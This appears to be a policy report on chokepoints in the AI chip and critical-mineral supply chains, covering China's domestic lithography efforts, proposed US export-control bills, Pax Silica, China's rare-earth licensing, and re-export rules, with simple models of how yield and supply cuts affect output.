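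Optical links carry data between servers as light, and a large training cluster needs enormous numbers of them. Liu describes a supply chain in which France's Soitec supplies the base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor supplies the wafers, and Lumentum in the United States and Sivers in Sweden supply the lasers, which are hard to make. But Chinese companies are among the largest makers of the finished modules, so restrictions on this trade could hurt the United States too.

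Long queues would make a turbine embargo cheap for a coalition to impose, even if it only delayed the project by a year or two. If every factory has sold its output for years ahead, a manufacturer that refuses one customer can sell to the next in line and lose very little money.

The table gives rough judgements of how long a state with China's money and engineers would need to replace each good. A smaller state would take much longer, if it managed at all.

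| Good | Main supplier states | Time to replace | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with German and American parts | Ten years or more | Yes |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, some from Japan | Five to ten years in large numbers | Yes |
| Deposition, etching and inspection tools | United States, Japan | Two to five years, longer for the best | Partly |
| Design software | United States, Germany | Three to five years | Partly |
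| Advanced photoresist | Japan | Three to five years or more | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Two to four years | Yes, for now |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | One to three years | Weak |
| Large transformers | China, Germany, Japan, South Korea | China makes its own | No, a queue |
| Heavy gas turbines | United States, Germany, Japan | Many years, but other power sources exist | Mostly a queue |
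| Cooling | Many | Months | No |
| Optical lasers and modules | United States, China, Japan, Europe | One to three years | Partly |

### China's attempt to replace the machines

China is the main test of these judgements. It has never had EUV machines, and American, Dutch and Japanese rules restrict its purchases of many other tools.

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China had begun mass-producing its own immersion machines. The report, carried in The Standard as *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state company. Production is planned at about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026. According to Reuters' source, the Chinese machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's. It also contains critical Japanese components,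 which a coalition could withhold.

A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would produce immersion machines at commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. The news from Shanghai is some evidence for an earlier date, but it is compatible with the forecast, because a few machines that still need testing are far from a product that factories can rely on every day.

Forecasts for EUV differ even more, largely because some refer to producing a few working chips and others to selling a reliable machine, which is much harder. China has a prototype, built with parts from older ASML machines, that occupies nearly a whole factory floor. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip, according to TrendForce (2026). The government wants working chips from it by 2028, and many observers think 2030 is more realistic. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress,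 but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. The AI Futures Project expects commercial production in the late 2030s.

A Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype EUV light source in autumn 2026 but did not switch it on. The company promised a commercial version in three to five years and claims an output of more than 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that the company measured this at the plasma, before the optics lose much of the light. An early series of ASML production machines delivered 125 to 150 watts after that loss, which was still far too little for mass production.

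Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are futile. He said China claimed to have a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. That is a good reason to discount the announcements, although South Korean experts may tend to underrate a competitor.

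### What China's factories produce

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), which doesn't name its source for the figures. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, gives an estimate of 1.5 million for the whole year, twice the 2025 total. If both figures are right, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, about 60% more than in the first. The same sources imply that its shipments rose by up to 50% between the halves of 2025, so this is ambitious but possible.

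Shipment counts make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Nvidia's best chips are roughly four times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to the Taiwanese article. If that ratio held for all their chips, Nvidia would also have to make about six times as many, and the number of chips would explain more of the gap than their quality.

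DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones, and that the real constraint from 2026 to 2028 was how many the factories could make. CEIAS (2026), a Central European institute that studies Asia, puts China's manufacturing of logic chips three to five years behind TSMC's. The estimates differ partly because the founder was comparing finished chips, and a designer can make up for some of the weakness of a manufacturing process by joining more chips together.

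Low output comes partly from low *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, a simple model gives

*yield = e*<sup>−*A* × *D*</sup>

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a process leaves 0.3 defects per square centimetre. About 74% of phone chips with an area of one square centimetre would work, but only 17% of AI chips with an area of six. Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but the disadvantage of large chips remains.

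This is why a new Chinese phone chip is little evidence that China can make AI chips. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on its newest process. TechInsights still expects yields too low for the process to be viable for data-centre chips. Huawei says that arranging the circuits cleverly will give its chips the density of a conventional 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian technology report. Reaching that density would not guarantee good yields.

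Chinese manufacturers plan to raise output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. As a rough estimate, if an immersion scanner makes 150,000 exposures a month and each advanced wafer needs 40, one scanner can handle 3,750 wafers a month, and the extra 470,000 would require about 125 scanners. China plans to build around 25 by the end of 2027, and they will probably be slower than ASML's. It could move scanners from the production of older chips, but it would then have fewer of those chips for cars and appliances. The target looks unrealistic unless ASML keeps selling to China or domestic scanner production grows very quickly after 2027.

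Memory may hold China back sooner than lithography. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, had 9.5% of world revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and can process about 300,000 wafers a month. It earned $19.6 billion in nine months, so it isn't short of money. Yet no Chinese company can make high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), and the United States bars the three established makers from selling it to China. CXMT has reportedly started trial production of HBM3E, a recent generation. Huawei ships memory of its own design but doesn't disclose who makes it, so outsiders can't tell whether China has solved the manufacturing problem or is using foreign supplies.

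The equipment controls seem to have slowed China considerably without stopping it. They would probably affect most other developer states differently, because China already had a large chip industry and many ASML machines before the controls tightened. A state that started without either would depend on finished chips for much longer.

### The bills in Congress

The equipment controls have a large gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service them. The MATCH Act, one of the three bills now attached to the US defence package, is meant to close this gap.

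Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as it stood in the spring of 2026. The bill would ban sales of immersion machines to anyone in China. It would also name SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and two other chipmakers in the law, and officials would normally refuse licences to supply their factories with equipment, parts or servicing. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, after which the US would extend its own rules to their companies.

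Eastland reports that by December, negotiators had replaced the proposed ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission. Congress had wanted to take decisions about Chinese factories away from the administration, but this change gives back perhaps the most important one. The two companion bills concern finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track or monitor advanced chips sent abroad.

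The Townhall column argues against all three. Its author voted in Congress in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He thinks chip controls are having the same effect, and cites Huawei's growth.

The satellite case is a fair warning about goods that other countries can learn to make within a few years. It is less convincing for EUV machines, which China still cannot make. It is also doubtful that controls caused Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency, which began with the Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the chip controls. In 2026, Beijing also restricted Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. In any case, a coalition that wants to stop a dangerous project soon could accept losing a market in ten years.

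### If the United States were the developer state

The United States designs the leading AI chips but depends on other countries to make them. Taiwan could stop manufacturing and packaging them. South Korea could withhold memory, which would leave Micron as the main supplier, and Micron makes much of its memory in Asia. Japan could withhold photoresist and chip-making tools. The Netherlands could refuse to sell or service EUV lithography machines.

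Withholding South Korean memory would probably work fastest. Every new accelerator needs memory, supplies are already tight, and Micron could not fill the gap quickly. Refusing to sell new EUV machines would hardly affect output for a year or two, because a factory needs that long to install them and start production. Refusing to service existing machines would take effect sooner. None of these measures would affect the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that American cloud companies already hold.

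Washington could retaliate, because ASML's EUV light sources come from Cymer, a California company that ASML owns, and TSMC's factories use many American tools and much American software. The United States also claims legal authority over many foreign products made with American technology. Washington can use these dependencies to block sales but not to compel them. If the Netherlands stopped servicing American factories, the United States could cut off ASML's light sources, but then nobody would get new EUV machines. Both sides would lose, though the United States could perhaps hold out longer because of the chips it already has.

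The research group Forethought proposes a different threat. It wants countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to secure access to American AI by threatening to sell chips and equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside mainstream politics today. It is also harder to carry out than refusing to supply the United States, because Washington can use American parts and rules to obstruct sales to China. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on the United States for their defence, which may be the biggest obstacle to either threat.

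American factories will weaken Taiwan's leverage in particular. TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024 and made its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell there in October 2025, though such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging at the time. A US government determined to continue AI development could seize the factory, but it would still need Dutch engineers, Japanese photoresist and Korean memory. The coalition's leverage would be greatest before the United States has built its own packaging and memory plants.

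### Pax Silica

The main supplier countries already have a forum, but the United States runs it. *Pax Silica* is a US State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

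Capistrano's *Why Pax Silica Is About More Than AI Chips* reports that ten more signatories, including the European Union, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The difference may come partly from how each author treats members that are not ordinary states, since Elcano had earlier listed Taiwan as a guest. A separate declaration on the opportunities of AI attracted 35 signatories, but signing it did not make them members.

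The group includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and with Taiwan it covers nearly every chokepoint in the table. Elcano says the group's declaration is non-binding and introduces no new chip policies, although the membership seems well suited to a coalition for sanctions against China. The State Department intends to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, processing and manufacturing, which Capistrano considers modest for the task. A planned scheme, Pax Pass, would speed up members' shipments through Panama. These measures help members trade with one another but don't oblige them to refuse any customer.

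Pax Silica's founders do not want to restrain AI either. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said at the June summit that governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Elcano argues that the arrangement divides the world into allies, who help build the supply chain, and clients, who may buy from it on Washington's terms.

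Even the allies have little assurance of access to American AI. In the month of the summit, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic, an American AI company, disable its newest models for all foreign nationals, then lifted the restriction about three weeks later. Pax Silica therefore serves mainly the United States, and secondarily members that want investment and a place in its supply chain. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan wanted to restrain an American AI project, they would have to coordinate outside Pax Silica.

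## Rare earths and other critical minerals

The United States and its allies control most of the chokepoints in chip-making equipment, but China dominates the supply of rare earths, gallium and germanium. Withholding these minerals would barely affect a Chinese AI project. If China joined a coalition against the United States or a third country, however, the minerals would probably be the most powerful export it could withhold.

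### Separation and magnets

Rare earths are 17 metals: scandium, yttrium and the 15 elements from lanthanum to lutetium. Most are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but few deposits are rich enough to mine. The industry divides them into light rare earths, such as neodymium and cerium, and heavy ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, which are scarcer and much more expensive.

Rare earth ores contain many of these metals together, and the metals are so chemically similar that separating them is harder than mining them. A refinery typically dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an organic liquid that absorbs one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each pass raises the ratio of the two elements by half, a refinery starting with equal amounts needs 17 passes to make one of them 99.9% pure. A real plant separates a dozen or more elements and tries to lose very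 little of any, so it runs hundreds of these steps.

Other factories turn the purified oxides into metal, then alloy, then magnets. Magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The strongest kind contains neodymium, iron and boron, and manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium so that the magnet still works when hot. In 2024 China made 94% of the world's sintered magnets, which factories press from powder and bake, up from about half in 2005. Hindustan Times' *China's lead in critical minerals* reports that China's share of refining fell to 85% in 2025 after new plants opened in the United States and Malaysia.

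A new American mine therefore doesn't end American manufacturers' dependence on China, because they still need someone to refine the ore and make the magnets. The machinery is also hard to get. Magnet makers use less dysprosium by spreading it only along the edges of a magnet's grains, but only one company outside China sells the equipment for this, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

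Bedford's *Rare Earths and Industry* (2025) attributes China's dominance to decades of state strategy as well as geology, so other countries could presumably build their own industries with enough time and money. Heavy rare earths are harder to source elsewhere, because nearly all the commercial deposits are in southern China and Myanmar. A mining executive quoted in Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) estimates that over 90% of heavy rare earths now come from Myanmar. China's dominance therefore depends partly on ore from Myanmar, which is unstable.

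### Where AI needs these minerals

Yttrium is probably the rare earth that matters most to chip factories. Etching machines carve circuits with a plasma that would also eat away the chamber walls, so manufacturers coat the walls with yttrium oxide. Jacobs reports in *The world is running out of yttrium* that one semiconductor executive rated the severity of the shortage in late 2025 at nine out of ten. The head of Great Lakes Semiconductor expected delays and higher costs, even if no factory had to shut at once. Coated chambers keep working after yttrium imports stop, so the effects would appear gradually as parts wore out.

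Chipmakers also polish wafers with powders that contain cerium. This gives China little leverage, since cerium is an abundant by-product of mining for more valuable rare earths, and mines outside China produce it too.

Integrated circuits account for 73% of American gallium consumption, according to US Geological Survey figures in the Hindustan Times. AI processors, however, are made of silicon. Gallium compounds mostly go into radio chips, power electronics and lasers, including some of the lasers in optical links. The IEA has estimated that by 2030 AI data centres may need gallium equal to up to 10% of today's world supply. Germanium goes mainly into optical fibre and infrared lenses.

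Erbium helps connect distant data centres. A signal in an optical fibre weakens as it travels, so operators insert short lengths of fibre containing a little erbium. A laser feeds energy into the erbium atoms, and the passing signal makes the atoms release that energy as more light of the same wavelength. According to an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, one such amplifier can boost many wavelengths at once without converting them to electricity. Links inside a building don't need erbium, according to the same article, and other amplifiers exist for long distances.

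The remaining uses are less direct. Hard drives contain neodymium magnets, as SMM's *Rare Earths in the AI Era* notes, and so do many motors that run cooling fans or position wafers inside chip-making machines. Yttrium also protects the blades of gas turbines from heat. Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah (2026), in *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI*, consider this reliance on yttrium a serious American weakness, because data-centre developers are building their own gas power plants. It would matter less to a government willing to burn coal instead.

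The table summarises these uses. The judgements about substitutes are rough.

| Mineral | Use in the AI supply chain | Substitutes | Chinese control, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | Coatings in etching chambers and gas turbines | Few in the short run | Licence |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Magnets that must work when hot | Larger or weaker magnets | Licence |
| Neodymium | Magnets in hard drives, fans and motors | Solid-state drives, other motors | Licence only for magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium |
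| Cerium | Polishing powders | Supply from outside China | Not on the 2025 lists |
| Erbium | Long-distance optical amplifiers | Other amplifiers | Licence rule on hold |
| Gallium | Lasers, power and radio chips | Silicon for some uses | Licence; ban on sales to the US on hold |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, infrared lenses | Some, with worse performance | Licence; ban on sales to the US on hold |

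AI is only a small part of what a mineral ban would affect. The IEA estimates that China's full set of rare-earth controls could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $3 trillion of car production. These figures are the total value of goods that can't be made without the minerals, so the actual loss would be smaller if factories found other supplies.

### China's rules

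China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, along with antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamond. That ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need a licence for each American customer. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told Voice of America that a separate ban on sales to the US military remains in place.

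On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule covers the metals, their alloys and compounds, and magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium (Huld, 2025, *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?*). The commerce ministry has 45 working days to decide on an application, but has sometimes taken longer. Officials review who will use each shipment and for what. The truce between Washington and Beijing did not suspend the April rule.

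In October 2025 China announced a much broader set of controls. It added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the elements it controlled. It also claimed authority over some goods made abroad, much as the United States does with its own technology. A Japanese company that made magnets with Chinese dysprosium, for example, would need Beijing's permission to sell them to Germany if the Chinese material made up at least 0.1% of the magnets' value. The company would also need permission if it used no Chinese material but relied on Chinese methods for refining or magnet-making.

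The October rules came close to a mineral control aimed at AI. Chinese officials would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips of the 14-nanometre class or finer, for making memory chips with at least 256 layers, and for AI research with potential military uses. Current AI processors are all well below 14 nanometres, so China could have used this clause to withhold materials from nearly any factory that makes them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought China probably wanted leverage in trade talks and perhaps also to degrade American and allied technology (IFP 2025).

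The November 2025 suspension, which now runs until 10 January 2027, came before most of these controls had taken effect. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it covered the five added elements and the 0.1% rule.

China has also tightened supply to particular buyers. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. On 22 June it barred all dual-use exports to ten American companies, as Sadden (2026) reported for the data company S&P Global. The ten include two companies that were trying to replace Chinese supply: MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth, a magnet maker. S&P Global's *China's tougher rare earths rules put pressure on supply* (2026) quotes an analyst who warned that the measure makes traders responsible for Chinese material that reaches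 a listed company several sales later. Some traders will probably refuse legal orders to avoid the risk.

The January expiry dates of the two suspensions could easily change again. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods, and China said it reserved the right to respond.

### How a cheap input can stop production

American demand for yttrium is roughly 470 tonnes a year, which would cost about $4 million at the Chinese price of about $9 a kilogram. A higher price alone would mostly not threaten the industries that use it. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would raise the price of a car by just 0.1%. The danger is that manufacturers cannot get enough of the metal at any price and have no substitute.

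Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is 0.2, a 10% rise in the relative price of a mineral leads manufacturers to use only about 2% less of it relative to other inputs. Suppose the mineral normally makes up a share *s* of costs, and supply falls to a fraction *m* of its normal level while all other inputs stay the same. A standard model gives output, as a fraction of its normal level, as

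*y = [s × m*<sup>ρ</sup> *+ (1 − s)]*<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where *ρ = (σ − 1) / σ*.

With σ = 0.2, ρ is −4. A mineral that makes up 0.1% of costs has *s* = 0.001. If its supply halves, *m*<sup>−4</sup> is 16, the bracket is 0.016 + 0.999 = 1.015, and output falls by about 0.4%. If its supply falls by 90%, *m*<sup>−4</sup> is 10,000, the bracket is about 11, and output falls by 45%.

| Cut in supply | Loss of output, σ = 0.2 | Loss of output, σ = 0.5 | Loss of output, σ = 1 |
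|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 75% | 5.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 45% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 72% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

A partial ban achieves very little, even when the mineral is hard to replace. A coalition that stopped three quarters of the supply would reduce the industry's output by about 5%, and most of the damage would come from stopping the last quarter. Leaks of 10% or 20% would therefore weaken a mineral ban much more than a chip ban, because each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power.

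The result also depends heavily on σ. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from patent data and finds that rare earths are complements to other inputs, so σ is below one. But the loss of output is 45% if σ is 0.2 and 1% if it is 0.5. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. In a single factory during its first week without magnets, σ is probably close to zero.

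In the same model, prices can rise enormously while factories keep working. The most that buyers will pay rises by a factor of (*y* / *m*)<sup>1/σ</sup>. If supply falls to 40% of normal, output falls by about 1%, and buyers will pay up to (0.99 / 0.4)<sup>5</sup>, or about 93 times the old price. Yttrium in 2026 looks similar. *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (Kern 2026) reports that Chinese exports of yttrium oxide had fallen to about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average, and that the European price was 125 times the Chinese one. The match is partly luck, because yttrium's actual cost share and elasticity vary by industry, but it suggests that a hundredfold price gap is compatible with a very small loss of production.

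Stockpiles postpone even that loss. To find how many months a stockpile will last, divide its size by the monthly gap between use and supply. Suppose a country holds six months of normal use when a ban cuts its imports by 90%. If its factories keep using the normal amount, the stockpile lasts 6 / 0.9, or nearly seven months. If they use half that amount, which reduces output by 0.4% in the example, the stockpile covers only 40% of normal use each month and lasts 15 months.

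Stockpiling rare earths is cheap. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. Realtid's *Nu får Kinas struptag konsekvenser*, a Swedish report, describes an American reserve called Project Vault, which has funding of up to $10 billion for critical minerals in general. A state developing AI that expected sanctions could keep itself supplied for a year or more for less than the price of one large data centre.

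### What the shortages of 2010 and 2025 did

In 2010 China cut its worldwide export quota for rare earths by about 40%. By most accounts, shipments to Japan largely stopped for about two months that autumn, during a dispute over a detained fishing-boat captain. The Japanese government and Japanese companies then worked together to use less, and Japanese demand for rare earths fell to 30% below its 2010 level. If all of that decline came from using less in each product, the same saving in the example would reduce the output lost to a 90% cut from 45% to about 26%.

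Alfaro and colleagues found that the 2010 restrictions spurred innovation in industries around the world. Industries that relied more on rare earths increased their rare-earth innovation and their exports, relative to those that relied on them less. In the model they fitted to the data, the new technology made up for the welfare losses from the restrictions. This gives governments reason to doubt that withholding minerals would hold back a rival for a decade. It is much weaker evidence about the first year of a ban, since companies need time to invent and install alternatives. The 2010 restrictions were also much milder than a determined embargo would be.

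The April 2025 controls sharply reduced exports of the listed elements and their magnets in April and May, and some car manufacturers cut production or temporarily closed factories. Ford closed its Chicago plant, which made the Explorer, because it had run out of magnets, according to a BBC report summarised in Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*. Officials then granted more licences and shipments recovered.

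Huld's figures for China's total rare-earth exports look far less dramatic. Exports grew by 4.8% in April compared with a year earlier, fell by 5.7% in May and jumped by 60.3% in June. Huld concludes that paperwork caused the delays and that Beijing did not intend to cut off supply. But the totals may hide much of the damage, because they include unrestricted rare earths such as cerium, which companies ship in bulk. Cerium cannot replace the dysprosium in the magnets that some car factories need.

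Japan's experience in 2026 is closer to a real embargo. Chinese customs recorded 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide going to Japan in September, down 92% from 51,000 a year earlier, and no exports of dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan in 2026. Yet in October Japanese officials and traders were warning that yttrium shortages could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months, according to a Financial Times report described in EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan had evidently found enough stock or other supplies to get through most of a year.

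Outsiders cannot tell how long such reserves will last. In late 2025, estimates of yttrium stocks outside China ranged from one to twelve months' use. A price analyst at Argus Media told Bloomberg that the market always looks thin until somebody finds 100 tonnes in a warehouse and offers it at $1 million a tonne.

The gap between Chinese and foreign prices has widened. In April 2026 the IEA found that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. By November buyers abroad were paying 12 times the Chinese price for gallium, 20 times for dysprosium and eight times for terbium, according to 聯合新聞網's *出口限制效應！大陸稀土境外價格狂飆 價差上看百倍*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Gallium became scarcer abroad even though China had suspended its ban on gallium sales to the United States, which suggests that licensing alone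 can severely restrict supply.

Some of the dysprosium premium comes from a US procurement rule. From January 2027, the Pentagon may no longer buy magnets that contain Chinese material, and traders told the price-reporting agency Fastmarkets that American buyers were paying extra to prepare for this. But the price of neodymium and praseodymium outside China fell in the third quarter because of oversupply. China's power over prices seems to be concentrated in the heavy rare earths and a few minor metals.

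### New supply outside China

Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, expects American dependence on Chinese rare earths to last well into the 2030s. In November President Trump predicted that the United States would catch up with China within ten months, but Gleason's estimate is far more plausible because refineries and magnet factories take years to build.

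The IEA expects existing facilities outside China, including their planned expansions, to meet about half of non-Chinese demand for mined magnet rare earths in 2035, a quarter of demand for refined ones and well under a fifth of demand for magnets. Closing these gaps would cost about $60 billion over a decade, a small amount for the governments concerned. Private investors hesitate because refineries outside China cost more to build and run, and because a project that looks profitable at today's prices could fail if Beijing relaxed its controls.

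Price guarantees can reduce this risk. The US Defense Department has promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) reports that MP booked $8.1 million of income under the guarantee in the third quarter of 2026. That is a very small cost for a government, but the guarantee covers light rare earths, where China has less control over supply.

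Yttrium is an example of how slowly new supply arrives even when buyers urgently need it. The Australian company Lynas does not expect to produce it in Malaysia until 2028. USA Rare Earth has sent samples from a demonstration plant to one customer. ReElement planned to make 200 to 400 tonnes a year from December 2025, according to PC Gamer, and the upper figure would cover most American demand. But in November 2026 North American buyers were still paying about $1,650 a kilogram, roughly 185 times the Chinese price, so ReElement's plant has not ended the shortage.

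Chinese exports may have helped more. *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026) reports from customs data that yttrium shipments to the United States rose in July. Wallstreetcn puts the combined world market for erbium and yttrium at only $100 million to $200 million a year. A government could pay for entirely new production at this scale, but building the plant and learning to run it would still take time.

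### A mineral ban compared with a chip ban

If China wanted to slow an American AI project by withholding minerals, a ban on sales to the United States alone would miss most of the factories that supply the project, which are in Taiwan and South Korea. China would have to cut off those countries too, or license minerals to them only if they stopped supplying the project. The suspended October rules would give it a legal basis for the second approach. But a coalition would most need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan for a chip ban, and withholding minerals from their factories would make them less willing to join.

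If China managed to cut off the chip factories, the factories would first use up their stocks. Chips already in production would continue through manufacturing and packaging for several months after that. AI companies could also outbid almost everyone for the remaining material. Even at $1,650 a kilogram, all the yttrium demanded in the United States would cost about $780 million a year, and chipmaking needs only part of that yttrium.

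A government could reserve scarce metals for AI. Suppose a country imports all its gallium, AI uses 10% of it, and a ban stops 80% of imports. The remaining 20% would be twice what AI needed, although other users would suffer badly. A particular supplier might still lack the right purity or form, but the ban would harm an AI project far less than the economy as a whole.

A chip ban would work much sooner than a mineral ban. If Taiwan stopped delivering processors, American companies would run short of new ones within weeks or months. A mineral ban would probably take one to three years to noticeably reduce the supply of new chips, and it might never do so if the targeted state had prepared. This is a rough estimate based on Japan's experience and the size of known stocks. If a lack of yttrium halted chip production in Japan or Taiwan within a few months, that would be good evidence that the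 estimate is too long.

Like a chip ban, a mineral ban would leave installed chips running. A ban on yttrium might be a partial exception, because some data centres depend on gas turbines, whose blades eventually need new yttrium-based coatings. Operators of those data centres would have years to find another source of power.

Restricting minerals is better suited to coercing a government than to depriving its AI project of supplies. The car factories that closed in 2025 had nothing to do with AI, and some closed within about two months of the new rules. A government might come under strong pressure from voters and manufacturers well before its AI project ran short of anything.

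A mineral ban would be almost pointless against a third country that imports finished servers, because that country has no chip factories that need the minerals. Against a large industrial state such as the United States, a mineral ban could reinforce a chip ban by making it harder to expand domestic chip production. The coalition would have to keep the mineral ban very tight, because even a quarter of the normal supply might be enough for the chip factories.

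## Goods and computing that arrive through third countries

A state that cannot buy chips or minerals from the countries that make them can often buy them from someone who already has some. For example, an American company might legally sell 1,000 chips to a dealer in Singapore, who resells them to a company in China. The resale is between two foreign companies outside the United States, and Singapore may have no law against it. A coalition can ask every transit country to pass such a law, or it can claim authority over the goods wherever they go, as the United States mostly does.

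### Rules that follow the goods

American export rules still apply to an American product after it leaves the country. The Singapore dealer therefore needs a re-export licence from BIS, just as the original seller would need an export licence to ship directly to China.

Export controls can be stricter on resale through a third country than on direct sale by the manufacturer. In January 2026, BIS eased its policy on the H200, but only for exports from the United States. Re-exports of the same chips to China still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). A Chinese company may therefore get permission to buy an H200 from Nvidia, but probably not from a dealer in Singapore.

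If a foreign manufacturer builds American parts into its own product, the United States applies a *de minimis* test, which exempts products with little American content:

*American share = value of controlled American content ÷ price of the finished product*

The product generally comes under American rules if American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. The share includes only parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination. Suppose a Malaysian company sells a $200,000 machine containing $40,000 of American parts that would need a licence for both China and Iran. The share is 20%, so the company can sell the machine to China without an American licence, but not to Iran. With $60,000 of these parts, the share would be 30%, and the sale to China would need a licence too.

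The test measures a part's cost, which may have little to do with its importance. A $5,000 component that nobody else makes is only 2.5% of the machine's price. BIS has removed the exemption in some sensitive cases. For example, its November 2026 rule on data centres covers American chips inside foreign-made servers however small their share of the price, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

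The *foreign direct product rule* can cover goods with no American parts if the manufacturer made them with certain American technology, software or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. In 2020 the United States used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The rule also matters for Nvidia's chips, because a processor shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia may never enter the United States. BIS extended the approach to more chip-making equipment in December 2024.

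Foreign companies obey these rules largely because the US government can cut off their American supplies. The rules would lose force if factories no longer needed American tools. They also couldn't be used to restrain an American AI project. To do that, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would need similar laws of their own. Taiwan, for example, would have to control what happens to chips it sends to Mexico, where manufacturers assemble many servers for American customers.

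### Rules that follow the buyer

The United States also requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this in May.

The Entity List names particular buyers. In September 2025 it had about 3,400 entries, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*.

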